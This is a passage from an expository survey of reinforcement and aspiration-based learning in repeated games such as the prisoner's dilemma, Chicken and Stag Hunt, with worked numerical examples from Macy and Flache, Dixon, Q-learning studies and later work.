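Suppose Ann and Bob have defected for a long time in the 4-3-1-0 game and both aspire to 1. Let λ be 0.9, and let the probability of switching be half the shortfall, up to a maximum of one half. A tremble then raises Ann's aspiration to 1.6. One possible sequence is:

| Round | Ann and Bob | Payoffs | Aspirations before the payoff | Chance of switching afterwards |
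|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.60, 1.00 | 0.30, 0 |
| 2 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 1.54, 1.00 | 0.50, 0 |
| 3 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.39, 1.30 | 0.19, 0.15 |
| 4 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.35, 1.27 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.51, 1.44 | 0, 0 |

Ann earns nothing by cooperating in round 2, but Bob earns 4, which raises his aspiration to 1.3. When they both defect again, neither is satisfied with a payoff of 1. If both happen to switch to cooperating in the same round, they earn 3 each, which satisfies them, and their aspirations rise towards 3.

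The chance that both players switch after round 3 is only 3 percent. If only one switches, that player gets 0, while the other gets 4 and comes to expect more. They usually get another chance once both are defecting again. A downward tremble has no such effect, because a player who aspires to 0.6 is satisfied with 1.

Mutual cooperation is harder to upset. If a tremble raises Ann's aspiration from 3 to 3.2, she will probably try defecting eventually and earn 4. Bob gets 0 and soon defects too, leaving both disappointed with 1. As long as both aspire to at least 2, each switches with probability one half after mutual defection, and they take eight rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation. Ann may defect again if she still aspires to more than 3, but the low payoffs in between lower her aspiration. The pair settles into mutual defection only if both aspirations fall nearly to 1 before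 they happen to cooperate in the same round.

### Why aspirations must move slowly

With λ = 0.99, an aspiration takes at least 41 rounds to fall from 3 to 2, even if the player earns 0 every round. The chance that Ann and Bob never cooperate together in those 41 rounds is about 1 percent. With λ = 0.5, four rounds of mutual defection lower both aspirations from 3 to about 1.1. Each player then switches with probability 0.06, and both switch at once with probability 0.004. These chances keep shrinking, so the pair will most likely keep defecting and earn 1 each.

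Aspirations that adjust quickly also make mutual defection harder to escape. After the tremble that raised Ann's aspiration to 1.6, her disappointment may fade before she switches actions. The chance that she never switches is 51 percent with λ = 0.5, 4 percent with λ = 0.9, and practically zero with λ = 0.99.

Trembles have to be rare because each one can disrupt cooperation, and the players need time to settle before the next. But a pair that starts content with mutual defection needs a tremble to leave it. If each player trembles once in 1,000 rounds, the pair waits about 500 rounds for the first tremble, which may be in the wrong direction. So initial aspirations can determine what happens over any period an experimenter could observe, even though they don't affect the long run in this model.

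### When the players want different outcomes

Karandikar and colleagues studied symmetric games with only one efficient outcome. Napel asked what happens when there are two efficient outcomes and the players disagree about which is better. In the ultimatum minigame, a proposer can offer an equal split, which gives both players 2, or an unequal split, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. The responder can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing.

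Napel proves that with slow updating and rare trembles, the players are again at an efficient outcome nearly all the time, but which one depends on how the trembles are distributed. They may spend almost all their time at the equal split, almost all at the unequal split, or a good part at each.

The prediction of efficiency also held in simulations far from the limit. With λ = 0.8 and a tremble in one round out of 20 for each player, the players disagreed in only 1.5 percent of rounds. They split equally in 62 percent and unequally in 37 percent.

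In these simulations, a player who was slower to lower an aspiration, or slower to switch after a big disappointment, earned more on average, because the other player tended to give in first. When both were slow to switch, they disagreed more often and earned less in total. Frequent trembles also helped a player, because an upward tremble can lead the player to challenge an unfavourable split, while a downward tremble during a favourable one usually has no effect. Napel points out that this advantage makes it doubtful that trembles would stay rare if successful types of player spread.

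### How slow is slow enough?

Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998), in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, studied win-stay, lose-shift players with changing aspirations. In the fastest case, a player aspires to whatever the previous round paid. Two such players who have been cooperating in the 4-3-1-0 game can't recover from a single mistake:

1. Ann defects by accident and gets 4, so she defects again. Bob gets 0 and switches to defection.
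2. Both get 1. Ann had 4 before and switches, but Bob had 0 and is satisfied.
3. Ann now gets 0 and Bob gets 4. Ann switches back, and both get 1 again.
4. This time Bob is the one who had 4 before, so he switches and gets 0 while Ann gets 4.

They then return to step 2 and repeat the cycle, averaging 1.5 each. Because one player has always just received a large payoff and the other nothing, they are never both disappointed with mutual defection in the same round.

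According to *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2011), Posch and colleagues proved that players cooperate if aspirations move extremely slowly and the payoff from exploiting a cooperator is not too large. Posch and colleagues themselves were pessimistic about other games, and suggested that a rule based only on one's own payoff is not enough in many social interactions.

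But aspirations don't need to adjust extremely slowly. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* derives an upper limit on the speed of adjustment for players who switch whenever they are disappointed. Let *h* = 1 − λ be the fraction of the gap that aspirations close each round. In the 4-3-1-0 game, both players start by defecting and aspiring to 1, and Ann cooperates once by accident.

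1. Bob gets 4, so his aspiration rises to 1 + 3*h*.
2. Both defect and get 1, and his aspiration falls to 1 + 3*h*(1 − *h*). He is disappointed and switches, while Ann, whose own aspiration has dropped below 1, keeps defecting.
3. Bob gets 0 for cooperating, and his aspiration falls to 1 + 3*h*(1 − *h*)² − *h*. Ann gets 4, and her aspiration rises above 1.
4. Both defect again. If Bob's aspiration is still above 1, both are disappointed with this result, and both cooperate in the next round.

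The escape therefore works if 3(1 − *h*)² is greater than 1, so *h* must be below about 0.42. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the limit is only 0.18, because the gain from exploiting the other player is smaller relative to the loss from being exploited. Bob's windfall therefore raises his expectations less.

Masuda and Nakamura simulated players who have a probability of cooperating and adjust it by a version of the Bush–Mosteller rule. After a payoff *u*, the size of the step is the absolute value of

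*s* = tanh[β(*u* − *A*)]

This lies between −1 and 1, and β measures how strongly players react. A positive *s* counts as a success and a negative *s* as a failure.

In a dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, pairs cooperated in a large share of rounds if *h* was small and β was above roughly 2.7. At that value, a payoff one unit above the aspiration moves the probability of repeating an action 99 percent of the way to certainty, so the players nearly follow win-stay, lose-shift. One hundred rounds were enough for this cooperation to emerge, and it declined only somewhat when players took the unintended action 10 percent of the time. Players who reacted weakly cooperated little, and an earlier, gentler rule by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache also produced much less cooperation.

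Aspirations can also move too slowly. With *h* below about 0.03, they had not settled after 1,000 rounds, and cooperation depended heavily on their starting levels. In a related set of games, raising *h* to about 0.25 made little difference to how large the benefits of cooperation had to be for pairs to cooperate. Simulated pairs can thus learn to cooperate within a reasonable time across a fairly wide range of values of *h*.

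These players learned to exploit a partner who always cooperated, and so earned more than 4.5 per round. They earned about 1 per round against a partner who always defected.

### Starting with high hopes

In a game of common interest, one outcome is best for everyone. *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* (Pazgal, 1998) proves that satisficing players with high enough initial aspirations reach this outcome with probability close to one, under certain assumptions about trembles. *Satisficing and Optimality in 2 x 2 Common Interest Games* (Kim, 1999) reaches a similar conclusion for players who start with aspirations near the best payoff and lower them slowly.

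The two hunters earn 3 each from a stag and 1 each from hares. If both start out hoping for 3, they are dissatisfied with hares and keep switching until they both go after the stag. High initial hopes have the same effect here as a tremble in the 1998 model. Kim adds that coordination takes longer when the best outcome is also the riskier one.

Masuda and Nakamura report that aspirations follow the player's average payoff over time in Kim's model, and the highest payoff the player has experienced in Pazgal's. Aspiring to the highest payoff so far does no harm when the same outcome is best for both players. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a player who has once earned 4 would never again be satisfied with 3.

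### Keeping up with others

People may also judge their payoffs by what others earn. In Vega-Redondo and Palomino's model of random matching, everyone bases their aspiration on a population statistic, such as the average payoff, and only partial cooperation survives.

The 4-3-1-0 game shows why. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 2*x*, and everyone aspires to this. Two groups are dissatisfied: cooperators who met a defector and got 0, and defectors who met another defector and got 1. If all dissatisfied players are equally likely to switch, the population settles at half cooperators. If the chance of switching is proportional to the shortfall, exploited cooperators switch more readily because they fall short by more. The flows in the two directions are then equal when

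*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + 2*x*) = (1 − *x*)² × 2*x*

This gives *x* = 1/4. Full cooperation can't last in either case, because a defector among cooperators earns 4, is satisfied, and doesn't have to face the same victim again.

Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, also ties aspirations to the average, but keeps the partners fixed. The economy has a great many identical markets with two firms each. Firms that persistently earn less than the average risk bankruptcy or takeover, so in the long run every firm must aspire to at least the average profit. A firm keeps its strategy if it reaches its aspiration and otherwise tries something else, with at least some minimum chance of picking each strategy.

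Suppose firms in 10 percent of the markets cooperate, which here means colluding against customers, and earn 3 each, while firms in the other 90 percent compete and earn 1 each. The average profit is 1.2, so every competing firm is dissatisfied. If each of them picks one of the two actions at random, a quarter of their markets become collusive, and the share of collusive markets rises to 32.5 percent. Colluding firms have no reason to change, because the economy-wide average in this game can't exceed 3. Meanwhile the average rises, and firms elsewhere must keep searching. Dixon proves that the share of collusive markets tends to 100 percent if at least some markets are collusive at some point.

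A firm that undercut its colluding rival would earn 4, but the gain would not last, because the undercut firm would earn less than the average and start searching. The theorem allows satisfied firms to try undercutting only if such experiments die out over time. The contrast with Vega-Redondo and Palomino suggests that fixed partners matter more for cooperation than whether players compare their payoffs with their own past payoffs or with other people's.

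Dixon also shows that the result fails if dissatisfied firms always switch to the best response, because they all switch to defection and markets that are not already collusive never become so. The result holds again if there is any small chance that firms choose differently. The result also fails if firms aspire to the highest profit that anyone has ever made, since two firms in the same market can't both earn 4.

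### When exploitation pays too well

Dixon's theorem requires that no unequal outcome give the two firms a higher total than the best equal one. The 4-3-1-0 game meets this condition because exploitation yields a total of 4 and mutual cooperation yields 6. If mutual cooperation instead gave each firm 2, and exploitation gave the exploiter 6 and the victim 0, markets with one exploiter and one victim would average 3 per firm. These markets could raise the economy's average above 2, and colluding firms would then become dissatisfied.

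The size of the temptation also matters in two-player models. *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (Cho and Matsui, 2005) models players who each aspire to the average of all their own past payoffs. Their aspirations move more slowly over time, since the thousandth payoff moves the average by only a thousandth of the gap. In the long run, the players cooperate if exploiting a cooperator pays only modestly more than cooperating does, and otherwise they don't. This is probably because, when the gain is very large, a player who has often exploited the other averages more than mutual cooperation pays, and so finds mutual cooperation disappointing. A similar restriction applies to the players in Posch and colleagues' model whose aspirations update slowly, so cooperation through moving aspirations seems to depend on a limited temptation even when updating is slow.

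### A lone decision maker

A moving aspiration can help a person who has no opponent. Suppose one option always gives a payoff of 1 and another always gives 0.5. A person with a fixed aspiration of 2 is never satisfied and keeps switching. If the aspiration moves towards the payoffs the person receives, it falls, and the person can settle on the better option.

The same adjustment can cause harm when payoffs are uncertain. *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) shows that it leads to a form of probability matching. Suppose that in the guessing task a correct guess pays 1, a wrong guess pays 0, and the left light comes on 70 percent of the time. A person who always guesses left averages 0.7 and comes to aspire to 0.7. Each wrong guess then falls 0.7 short of that aspiration and pushes the person towards the right light, although always guessing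 left is still the best policy.

If each adjustment is proportional to the gap between payoff and aspiration, the person settles into guessing left about 68 percent of the time and is correct on 57 percent of trials. With an aspiration fixed at 0, the person would learn only from rewards and, with small steps, would almost certainly end up correct on 70 percent of trials. In repeated games whose payoffs are not random, this problem disappears once both players have settled, because each receives exactly what they expect.

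### Noisy payoffs

Cooperation under the 1998 rule is therefore vulnerable to noise. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2.8 or 3.2 with equal probability. Once Ann and Bob aspire to about 3, half of their payoffs fall short by 0.2. Each player then defects with a probability of about 5 percent per round, so one of them defects after about ten rounds on average. The low payoffs that follow lower the players' aspirations, so 2.8 satisfies them again until their aspirations climb back.

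Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, deals with noise by having players change their choice probabilities gradually, so that one bad payoff has little effect. All payoffs must be positive. After a payoff *u*, the probability *x* of the chosen action becomes

*x* + εφ(1 − *x*)

Here ε is a small step size. If *u* is at least as high as the aspiration *A*, φ is *u*. Otherwise φ is the larger of *u* + ζ(*u* − *A*) and a small positive number *h*, where ζ measures how much disappointment matters. Aspirations adjust to payoffs more slowly than the choice probabilities do, and players occasionally choose at random.

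With ε = 0.1, ζ = 1 and *h* = 0.1, a payoff of 2 raises an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 if the player aspired to 2, but only to 0.505 if the player aspired to 4. A payoff below the aspiration slows the reinforcement of an action but never makes the action less likely.

Chasparis proves that as random choices become rare, players spend almost all their time repeating a single combination of actions, even with a little noise. A companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), shows that if the steps and noise are small enough, these combinations are pure Nash equilibria in every weakly acyclic game. In such a game, players can get from any combination of actions to a pure Nash equilibrium through a series of changes, each of which benefits the player who makes it.

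The prisoner's dilemma is weakly acyclic, since two cooperators can reach mutual defection by switching one after the other. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, so Chasparis's players end up there, while Karandikar and colleagues' players mostly cooperate. Both models have slow aspirations and rare trembles, but they differ in what an exploited player does. If Ann defects by accident in the 4-3-1-0 game, with 1 added to every payoff to make them all positive, she gets 5 and becomes more inclined to defect. Bob gets 1, far below the 4 he expected, but under Chasparis's rule this still slightly reinforces cooperation, so he goes on cooperating. Ann learns to exploit him, and his aspiration sinks towards 1. When he eventually tries defecting, he gets 2, is pleased, and learns to defect as well. Under Karandikar and colleagues' 1998 rule, Bob's disappointment would soon have led him to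 defect, and Ann would have lost her gain while both still expected more than mutual defection pays.

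## Cooperation by a lucky streak: Macy and Flache, 1991 to 2026

Karandikar and colleagues' players escape mutual defection because their aspirations change. In 1991 the sociologist Michael Macy described an escape that also works with fixed aspirations. Two players adjust their chances of cooperating after every round and mostly make no progress toward cooperation, until by luck they make the same choice several times in a row. Each time, both become more likely to cooperate, and eventually they cooperate almost always. Macy called this stochastic collusion, because the players come to cooperate by chance, without an agreement.

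The idea was meant to explain why long relationships often survive the temptation to cheat. For example, a firm may be tempted to serve a promising new client before an old one who has already paid. Flache and Macy (2006), in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, trace the model to Rapoport and Chammah's use of the Bush–Mosteller rule in the 1960s. The model's players only associate what they did with what happened next, even if the link is a coincidence, and don't calculate the future value of the relationship.

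### The rule

Macy and Andreas Flache studied the model at length in 2002, in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*. A player with aspiration level *A* first turns the payoff *u* into a stimulus:

*s* = (*u* − *A*) / (largest gap between *A* and any payoff in the game)

The stimulus lies between −1 and 1. With a learning rate *l* between 0 and 1, the probability *p* of the chosen action then takes a Bush–Mosteller step:

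- if *s* is positive, *p* becomes *p* + *ls*(1 − *p*)
- if *s* is negative, *p* becomes *p* + *lsp*

In the 4-3-1-0 dilemma with an aspiration of 2, the largest gap is 2. If *l* is 0.5 and both players cooperate with probability one half, a round can change a player's probability of cooperating as follows:

| Outcome | Player's payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
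| Both cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both defect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

Here, the change in each player's probability of cooperating depends only on whether the two choices match. Mutual defection disappoints both players and pushes them towards cooperation as much as mutual cooperation does. If the choices differ, the exploited player is discouraged from cooperating while the other is rewarded for defecting, and both probabilities fall equally. Two players who start with equal probabilities therefore always have equal probabilities.

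### Where the players hover

Suppose both players cooperate with probability *p*.

1. Their choices match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and *p* then rises by *l*(1 − *p*)/2.
2. Their choices differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and *p* then falls by *lp*.
3. The expected change is zero if [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] × (1 − *p*)/2 = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *p*.
4. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)/2 gives *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 4*p*², so (1 − *p*)² = 3*p*².
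5. Therefore 1 − *p* = √3 × *p*, and *p* = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37.

*p* tends to rise when it is below 0.37 and fall when it is above. Macy and Flache called such a point a self-correcting equilibrium. The players keep getting both satisfactory and unsatisfactory payoffs there, but the effects on *p* cancel on average. They earn about 1.73 per round, less than the 2 they aspire to.

The expected change is zero at a second point, *p* = 1, where the division in step 4 is not allowed. Two players who are certain to cooperate get 3 every time, are satisfied, and never change. This is a self-reinforcing equilibrium, a state in which each player always takes the same action and is satisfied with the result.

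On average, *p* moves away from this state, even when it starts very close. At *p* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.5, the choices match 82 percent of the time, which raises *p* to 0.925. In the other 18 percent of rounds *p* drops to 0.45, so on average it falls to 0.84. But the most likely result is a small increase, and each increase makes the next one more likely. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that two players at 0.9 have about a 44 percent chance of cooperating in every round from then on. If the streak breaks, *p* drops for both players, and another streak can start later.

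### Learning speed

The players' learning speed heavily affects how long they wait for a successful streak. The table shows the chance that two players whose probability of cooperating is near 0.37 will make matching choices in every later round, and so end up cooperating without a setback.

| Learning rate | Probability of cooperating after one match | Chance of an unbroken streak |
|---|---|---|
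| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1 in 55 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1/16 | 0.39 | 1 in 500 trillion |

Slow learners need many more matches to approach certainty. Each mismatch also sets them back less, so they can still succeed after a few, and their real chances are better than the last row suggests. But those chances are low enough to explain why most of the slow pairs in Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations were still near 0.37 after two million rounds.

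Izquierdo and colleagues began with a puzzle in Macy and Flache's results. In some of the 2002 experiments, every simulated pair "locked in" to mutual cooperation. But under the learning rule, a probability of cooperating that starts between 0 and 1 can approach 1 without ever reaching it, so some chance of defection always remains. If a simulated probability equals exactly 1, the simulation has departed from the model, perhaps because the computer rounded the number.

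Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) upheld the conclusion in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*. They proved that play converges to a self-reinforcing equilibrium in every fixed-aspiration game Macy and Flache had studied that has one. They also separated three phases, using terms from the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson. In the medium run, the players follow the average drift, which at a learning rate of 1/16 takes their probability of cooperating from 0.5 to nearly 0.37 in about 50 rounds. In the long run, they hover near that value. They settle into cooperation only in the "ultralong run". Fast learners go through the phases so quickly that it is hard to tell one from the next.

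The replication also tightened a definition. Flache and Macy had called a point self-correcting if the expected change there was zero and both reward and punishment were possible. Izquierdo and colleagues found a counterexample in a Stag Hunt, the game of the two hunters. Suppose hunting the stag together pays 4, hunting hares while the other goes after the stag pays 3, hunting hares together pays 1, and going after the stag alone pays 0. With an aspiration of 0.5, the expected change in the probability of choosing the stag works out as

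*lp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)/7

The average drift is zero at one half, positive above it and negative below it, so two players who move slightly away from one half together tend to keep moving away from it. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore require that players who start near the point approach it under the average drift.

### Aspirations too low and too high

All of this assumed an aspiration of 2. In the 4-3-1-0 dilemma, the aspiration level determines which outcomes can satisfy both players, and so where they can settle:

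| Aspiration of both players | Outcomes that satisfy both | Where play leads without trembles |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection | One or the other, depending on luck and the starting point |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
| Above 3 | None | Nowhere: the players keep changing |

With an aspiration of 0.5, players drift towards defection on average, whatever their probability of cooperating between 0 and 1. In Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations with a learning rate of 0.5, about 70 percent of the pairs who started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating still ended up cooperating, and about 30 percent ended up defecting.

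When both players aspire to a payoff of 3.5, each is satisfied only by exploiting the other, who then gets the worst payoff. Their probability of cooperating hovers at about 0.43. This is higher than the 0.37 of players who aspire to 2, but players who aspire to 3.5 can't settle into mutual cooperation, because that disappoints them too.

Aspirations just below 3 cause a milder version of the same problem. A player who aspires to 2.5 is only slightly pleased with 3, so at a learning rate of 0.5, a round of mutual cooperation closes a tenth of the gap between the player's probability of cooperating and 1, instead of a quarter. If both players start with a probability of 0.9, the chance that they cooperate in every round from then on is 13 percent instead of 44 percent. Cooperation is still certain in the end, but players with lower aspirations reach it more easily, as long as they aspire to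 more than mutual defection pays.

### Three dilemmas

Macy and Flache compared the prisoner's dilemma with Chicken and Stag Hunt in terms of greed and fear. In Chicken, players are tempted to exploit a cooperator, but would rather give in if the other player defects. In Stag Hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but each player fears cooperating alone. The prisoner's dilemma has both the temptation and the fear. Flache and Macy give the example of a work team that can earn a bonus. The team is playing Stag Hunt if the bonus requires everybody's effort, and Chicken if it requires only some members to work hard and each would rather leave that to the others.

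The three games can use the same four payoffs in different orders. The values in the last two columns are for an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Game | Both cooperate | Exploit the other | Both defect | Be exploited | Players hover at | Chance of cooperating in every round from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.15% |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
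| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 8% |

In all three games, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, so they eventually reach it. They reach it most easily in Stag Hunt, where it brings the highest payoff and each success closes half of the remaining gap to certain cooperation. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome and drives players away from defection faster than in the prisoner's dilemma.

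Low aspirations create different traps in different games. With an aspiration of 0.5, players of Stag Hunt can get stuck in mutual defection, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, nobody is satisfied with the 0 from mutual defection, but a player who always gives in earns 1 and may accept that indefinitely. High aspirations are less of a problem in Stag Hunt, where even players who aspire to 3.5 are satisfied with mutual cooperation.

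### Small mistakes

The convergence theorems assume that players never defect by accident. A single accidental defection cuts both players' probability of cooperating from nearly 1 to 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.5, and to 0.75 at a rate of 0.25. Although the initial drop is smaller for the slower learners, they usually take much longer to recover, because their probability drifts down to 0.37 and they then need a rarer streak of mutual cooperation. In Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations, pairs with the faster rate soon returned to cooperation after each accident, while pairs with the slower rate spent long periods near 0.37.

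For players with low aspirations, trembles can reverse the outcome. Most pairs who started at 0.9 with an aspiration of 0.5 cooperated if nobody made mistakes, but nearly all ended up defecting if players occasionally did. As in Bendor and colleagues' model, one player's mistake can break up mutual cooperation but not mutual defection.

Izquierdo found the same pattern among players who use case-based reasoning, recalling similar past situations and repeating what worked best in them. Under both kinds of learning, the outcomes that last longest tend to be protected Nash equilibria, such as mutual defection. Mutual cooperation isn't one, so the players' aspirations have to sustain it in the dilemma.

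Flache and Macy contrast this with framing theory, in which people in a relationship follow a norm of solidarity and ignore small temptations. If a partner breaks the norm too often, people start to think only of their own gain, and the relationship deteriorates permanently. Learners can recover from any number of breakdowns, because mutual defection keeps disappointing them. The difference is testable, although a pair that learns slowly might not recover before observation ends.

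### Adding the power law of practice

The learning rate in these models never changes, whereas Roth and Erev's players learn more slowly as they gain experience. In *Stochastic Collusion and the Power Law of Learning*, Flache and Macy (2002) built a general model that contains both the Bush–Mosteller and the Roth–Erev rules. They found that pairs of players can reach self-reinforcing cooperation by chance under either rule. A simple combination of the two rules shows that the stability of this cooperation is a separate question.

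Suppose two players have an aspiration of 2. After each round, they add the difference between payoff and aspiration to the propensity of the action they took, and they choose actions in proportion to their propensities. Each starts with a propensity of 5 for both cooperation and defection, and then both cooperate for 100 rounds. The propensity to cooperate rises by 1 each round and reaches 105, so each player still defects with probability 5/110, or 4.5 percent. After the same streak, a Bush–Mosteller player with a learning rate of 0.5 would defect with a probability of less than one in a trillion. The first pair will therefore certainly defect eventually. When one of them does, that player's propensity to defect rises by 2, twice the gain from a round of mutual cooperation, and on average defection slowly becomes more likely again.

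Failure speeds up learning, because it makes the totals smaller. Two players with propensities of 2 for cooperation and 20 for defection are likely to defect together many times, and each time their propensity to defect falls by 1. After 18 such rounds both propensities are 2, the players are as likely to cooperate as to defect, and the next payoff will change their behaviour a lot. Disappointed pairs therefore get new chances to find cooperation, but a lucky streak is no longer enough to make it last.

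### Q-learning

Q-learning, the rule from computer science that keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, has no aspiration level. In its simplest form, a learner that earns *u* moves the estimate *Q* for the action it took a fraction α of the way towards *u*:

*Q* becomes (1 − α)*Q* + α*u*

The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes experiments with another. The estimate for the other action serves partly as an aspiration, since the learner switches when the estimate for its current action falls below it.

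Suppose Ann and Bob both value cooperation at 3 and defection at 1, and have been cooperating. Ann tries defection once and earns 4, while Bob earns 0. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, Ann's estimate for defection rises to only 1.3 and Bob's for cooperation falls to only 2.7, so both go on cooperating. With α = 0.9, Ann's estimate rises to 3.7 and Bob's falls to 0.3, so both defect in the next round. In this example, both switch to defection when α is above 2/3. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives a general formula for how the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether learners who experiment less and less end up cooperating or defecting.

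Learners who experiment independently can still become linked through their payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that they make the same choice too often for either to learn the true value of defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation then looks better than defection to both, as it did to the player in the earlier example who had seen ten rounds of mutual cooperation and ten of mutual defection. As a result, they go through irregular cycles in which they cooperate most of the time.

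### Learners who remember the last round

In full Q-learning, the learner keeps separate estimates for each situation and also counts the value of the situation its action leads to. In a repeated game, the situation can be what both players did in the last round. The learner can then discover a strategy such as win-stay, lose-shift, which earlier models had assumed. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) lists this strategy, also called Pavlov, among those that two Q-learners can settle on.

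Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, examined how likely learners are to find it. They used a close relative of Q-learning called Expected SARSA. Two such learners can settle on three pairs of strategies if they rarely experiment:

- both always defect
- both cooperate only after a round of mutual cooperation
- both follow win-stay, lose-shift

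Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is not among them. Under the second strategy, a single random defection ends cooperation until the pair reaches mutual cooperation again by chance. Only win-stay, lose-shift is robust to experiments.

The learners must also give future payoffs enough weight. In the 4-3-1-0 game, a player who defects against a win-stay, lose-shift partner gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, when both defect. If the learners never experiment, the strategy is stable when a payoff in the next round counts for more than half as much as one now. If they experiment by choosing at random in 10 percent of rounds, this threshold rises to about 0.62, according to Barfuss and Meylahn's formula.

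Learners may never find a strategy, even if it is stable. Barfuss and Meylahn first gave the learners perfect information about how well each action would do against the partner's current strategy. When the learners adjusted fully to this information at every step, at most 1.6 percent of the possible starting strategies led to win-stay, lose-shift. When they adjusted in small steps, up to 40 to 50 percent of random starting estimates did.

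They then gave the learners less accurate information. The learners kept their strategies fixed for a few thousand rounds, estimated the value of each action from those rounds, and updated. Because the number of rounds was limited, the estimates contained sampling errors. The share of pairs that ended up with win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80 percent. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that the errors dislodge pairs from the two less cooperative arrangements more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift, so pairs gradually collect there.

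This resembles stochastic collusion, in which the average drift would keep players at 0.37 forever, but chance moves them away from it. In both models, the helpful randomness arises because players learn from individual rounds instead of averages. Random actions are a different kind of noise, and too many harm cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn found little cooperation when learners chose at random 30 percent of the time. *Lévy noise promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with reinforcement learning* reports that noise in the payoffs can also help, and that Q-learners cooperate more when payoffs are occasionally subject to very large shocks than when the shocks follow a normal distribution.

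The learners in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations took around 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and around a million if they updated after every round. Software that sets prices might play that many rounds, but people in a laboratory don't. The results also cover only learners who pick the action that looks best except when they experiment, and might not hold under logit choice.

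### Can it pay to learn badly?

Even if noise helps a pair, a noisy learner might do worse than a precise partner, and natural selection would then remove the noise. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let the precision of learning evolve. Their players compare the current payoff with what the other action would have earned against the partner's present choice. If switching would change the payoff by *d*, they switch with probability

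1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*))

As in logit choice, players with a higher β make less noisy choices. They need to know forgone payoffs, so this is not strictly reinforcement learning. Pairs play for a long time with fixed β, and players who earn more have more offspring, who inherit their β with small mutations.

In Chicken, the noisier player can earn more than the other. In one of Couto and colleagues' examples, the payoffs are 1.5 for exploiting the other player, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for being exploited and 0 for mutual defection. Ann has a β of 2 and Bob has a β of 16.

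1. When Bob exploits Ann, she would lose only 0.1 by defecting too, and given the chance she does so with probability 0.45.
2. Both now earn 0. Bob can gain 0.1 by giving in, and given the chance he does so with probability 0.83.
3. Ann now earns 1.5 and would lose 0.5 by switching, so she switches with probability 0.27.

Ann therefore leaves the arrangement she dislikes more readily than the one she likes, and Bob is precise enough to accommodate her. When β evolves in this game, it rises from 0, because completely random players do badly, but stops at about 5.6. In one Stag Hunt, the population splits into noisy learners and precise ones. Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning, and for each found games in which some noise survives selection.

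In most prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, the more precise learner defects more often and gets a higher payoff, so β rises without limit. Average payoffs fall as the population gets better at learning. The exceptions are dilemmas in which exploiting a cooperator yields only slightly more than cooperating. In these, a noisy player's occasional cooperation makes the partner more likely to cooperate too, which can give the noisy player a higher payoff than always choosing the better action would.

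## Reinforcement against belief learning, 1994 to 2026

Couto and colleagues' players compare what they earned with what the other action would have earned. Most of the learners in earlier models can't make this comparison, because they know neither the payoff table nor the partner's moves. People who can see both may also predict what the partner will do next. From 1994 onwards, economists tested whether people in repeated games learn by making such predictions or mainly from their own rewards. Their answers conflicted, partly because they used different games, information and measures of success, and partly because the standard statistical tests were less reliable than they seemed.

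### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to calculate equilibria. A player counts how often the partner has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as probabilities for the next round, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and Ann earns 4 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. If Bob has shown tails in six of ten rounds, Ann expects 2.4 from tails and 1.6 from heads, so she shows tails.

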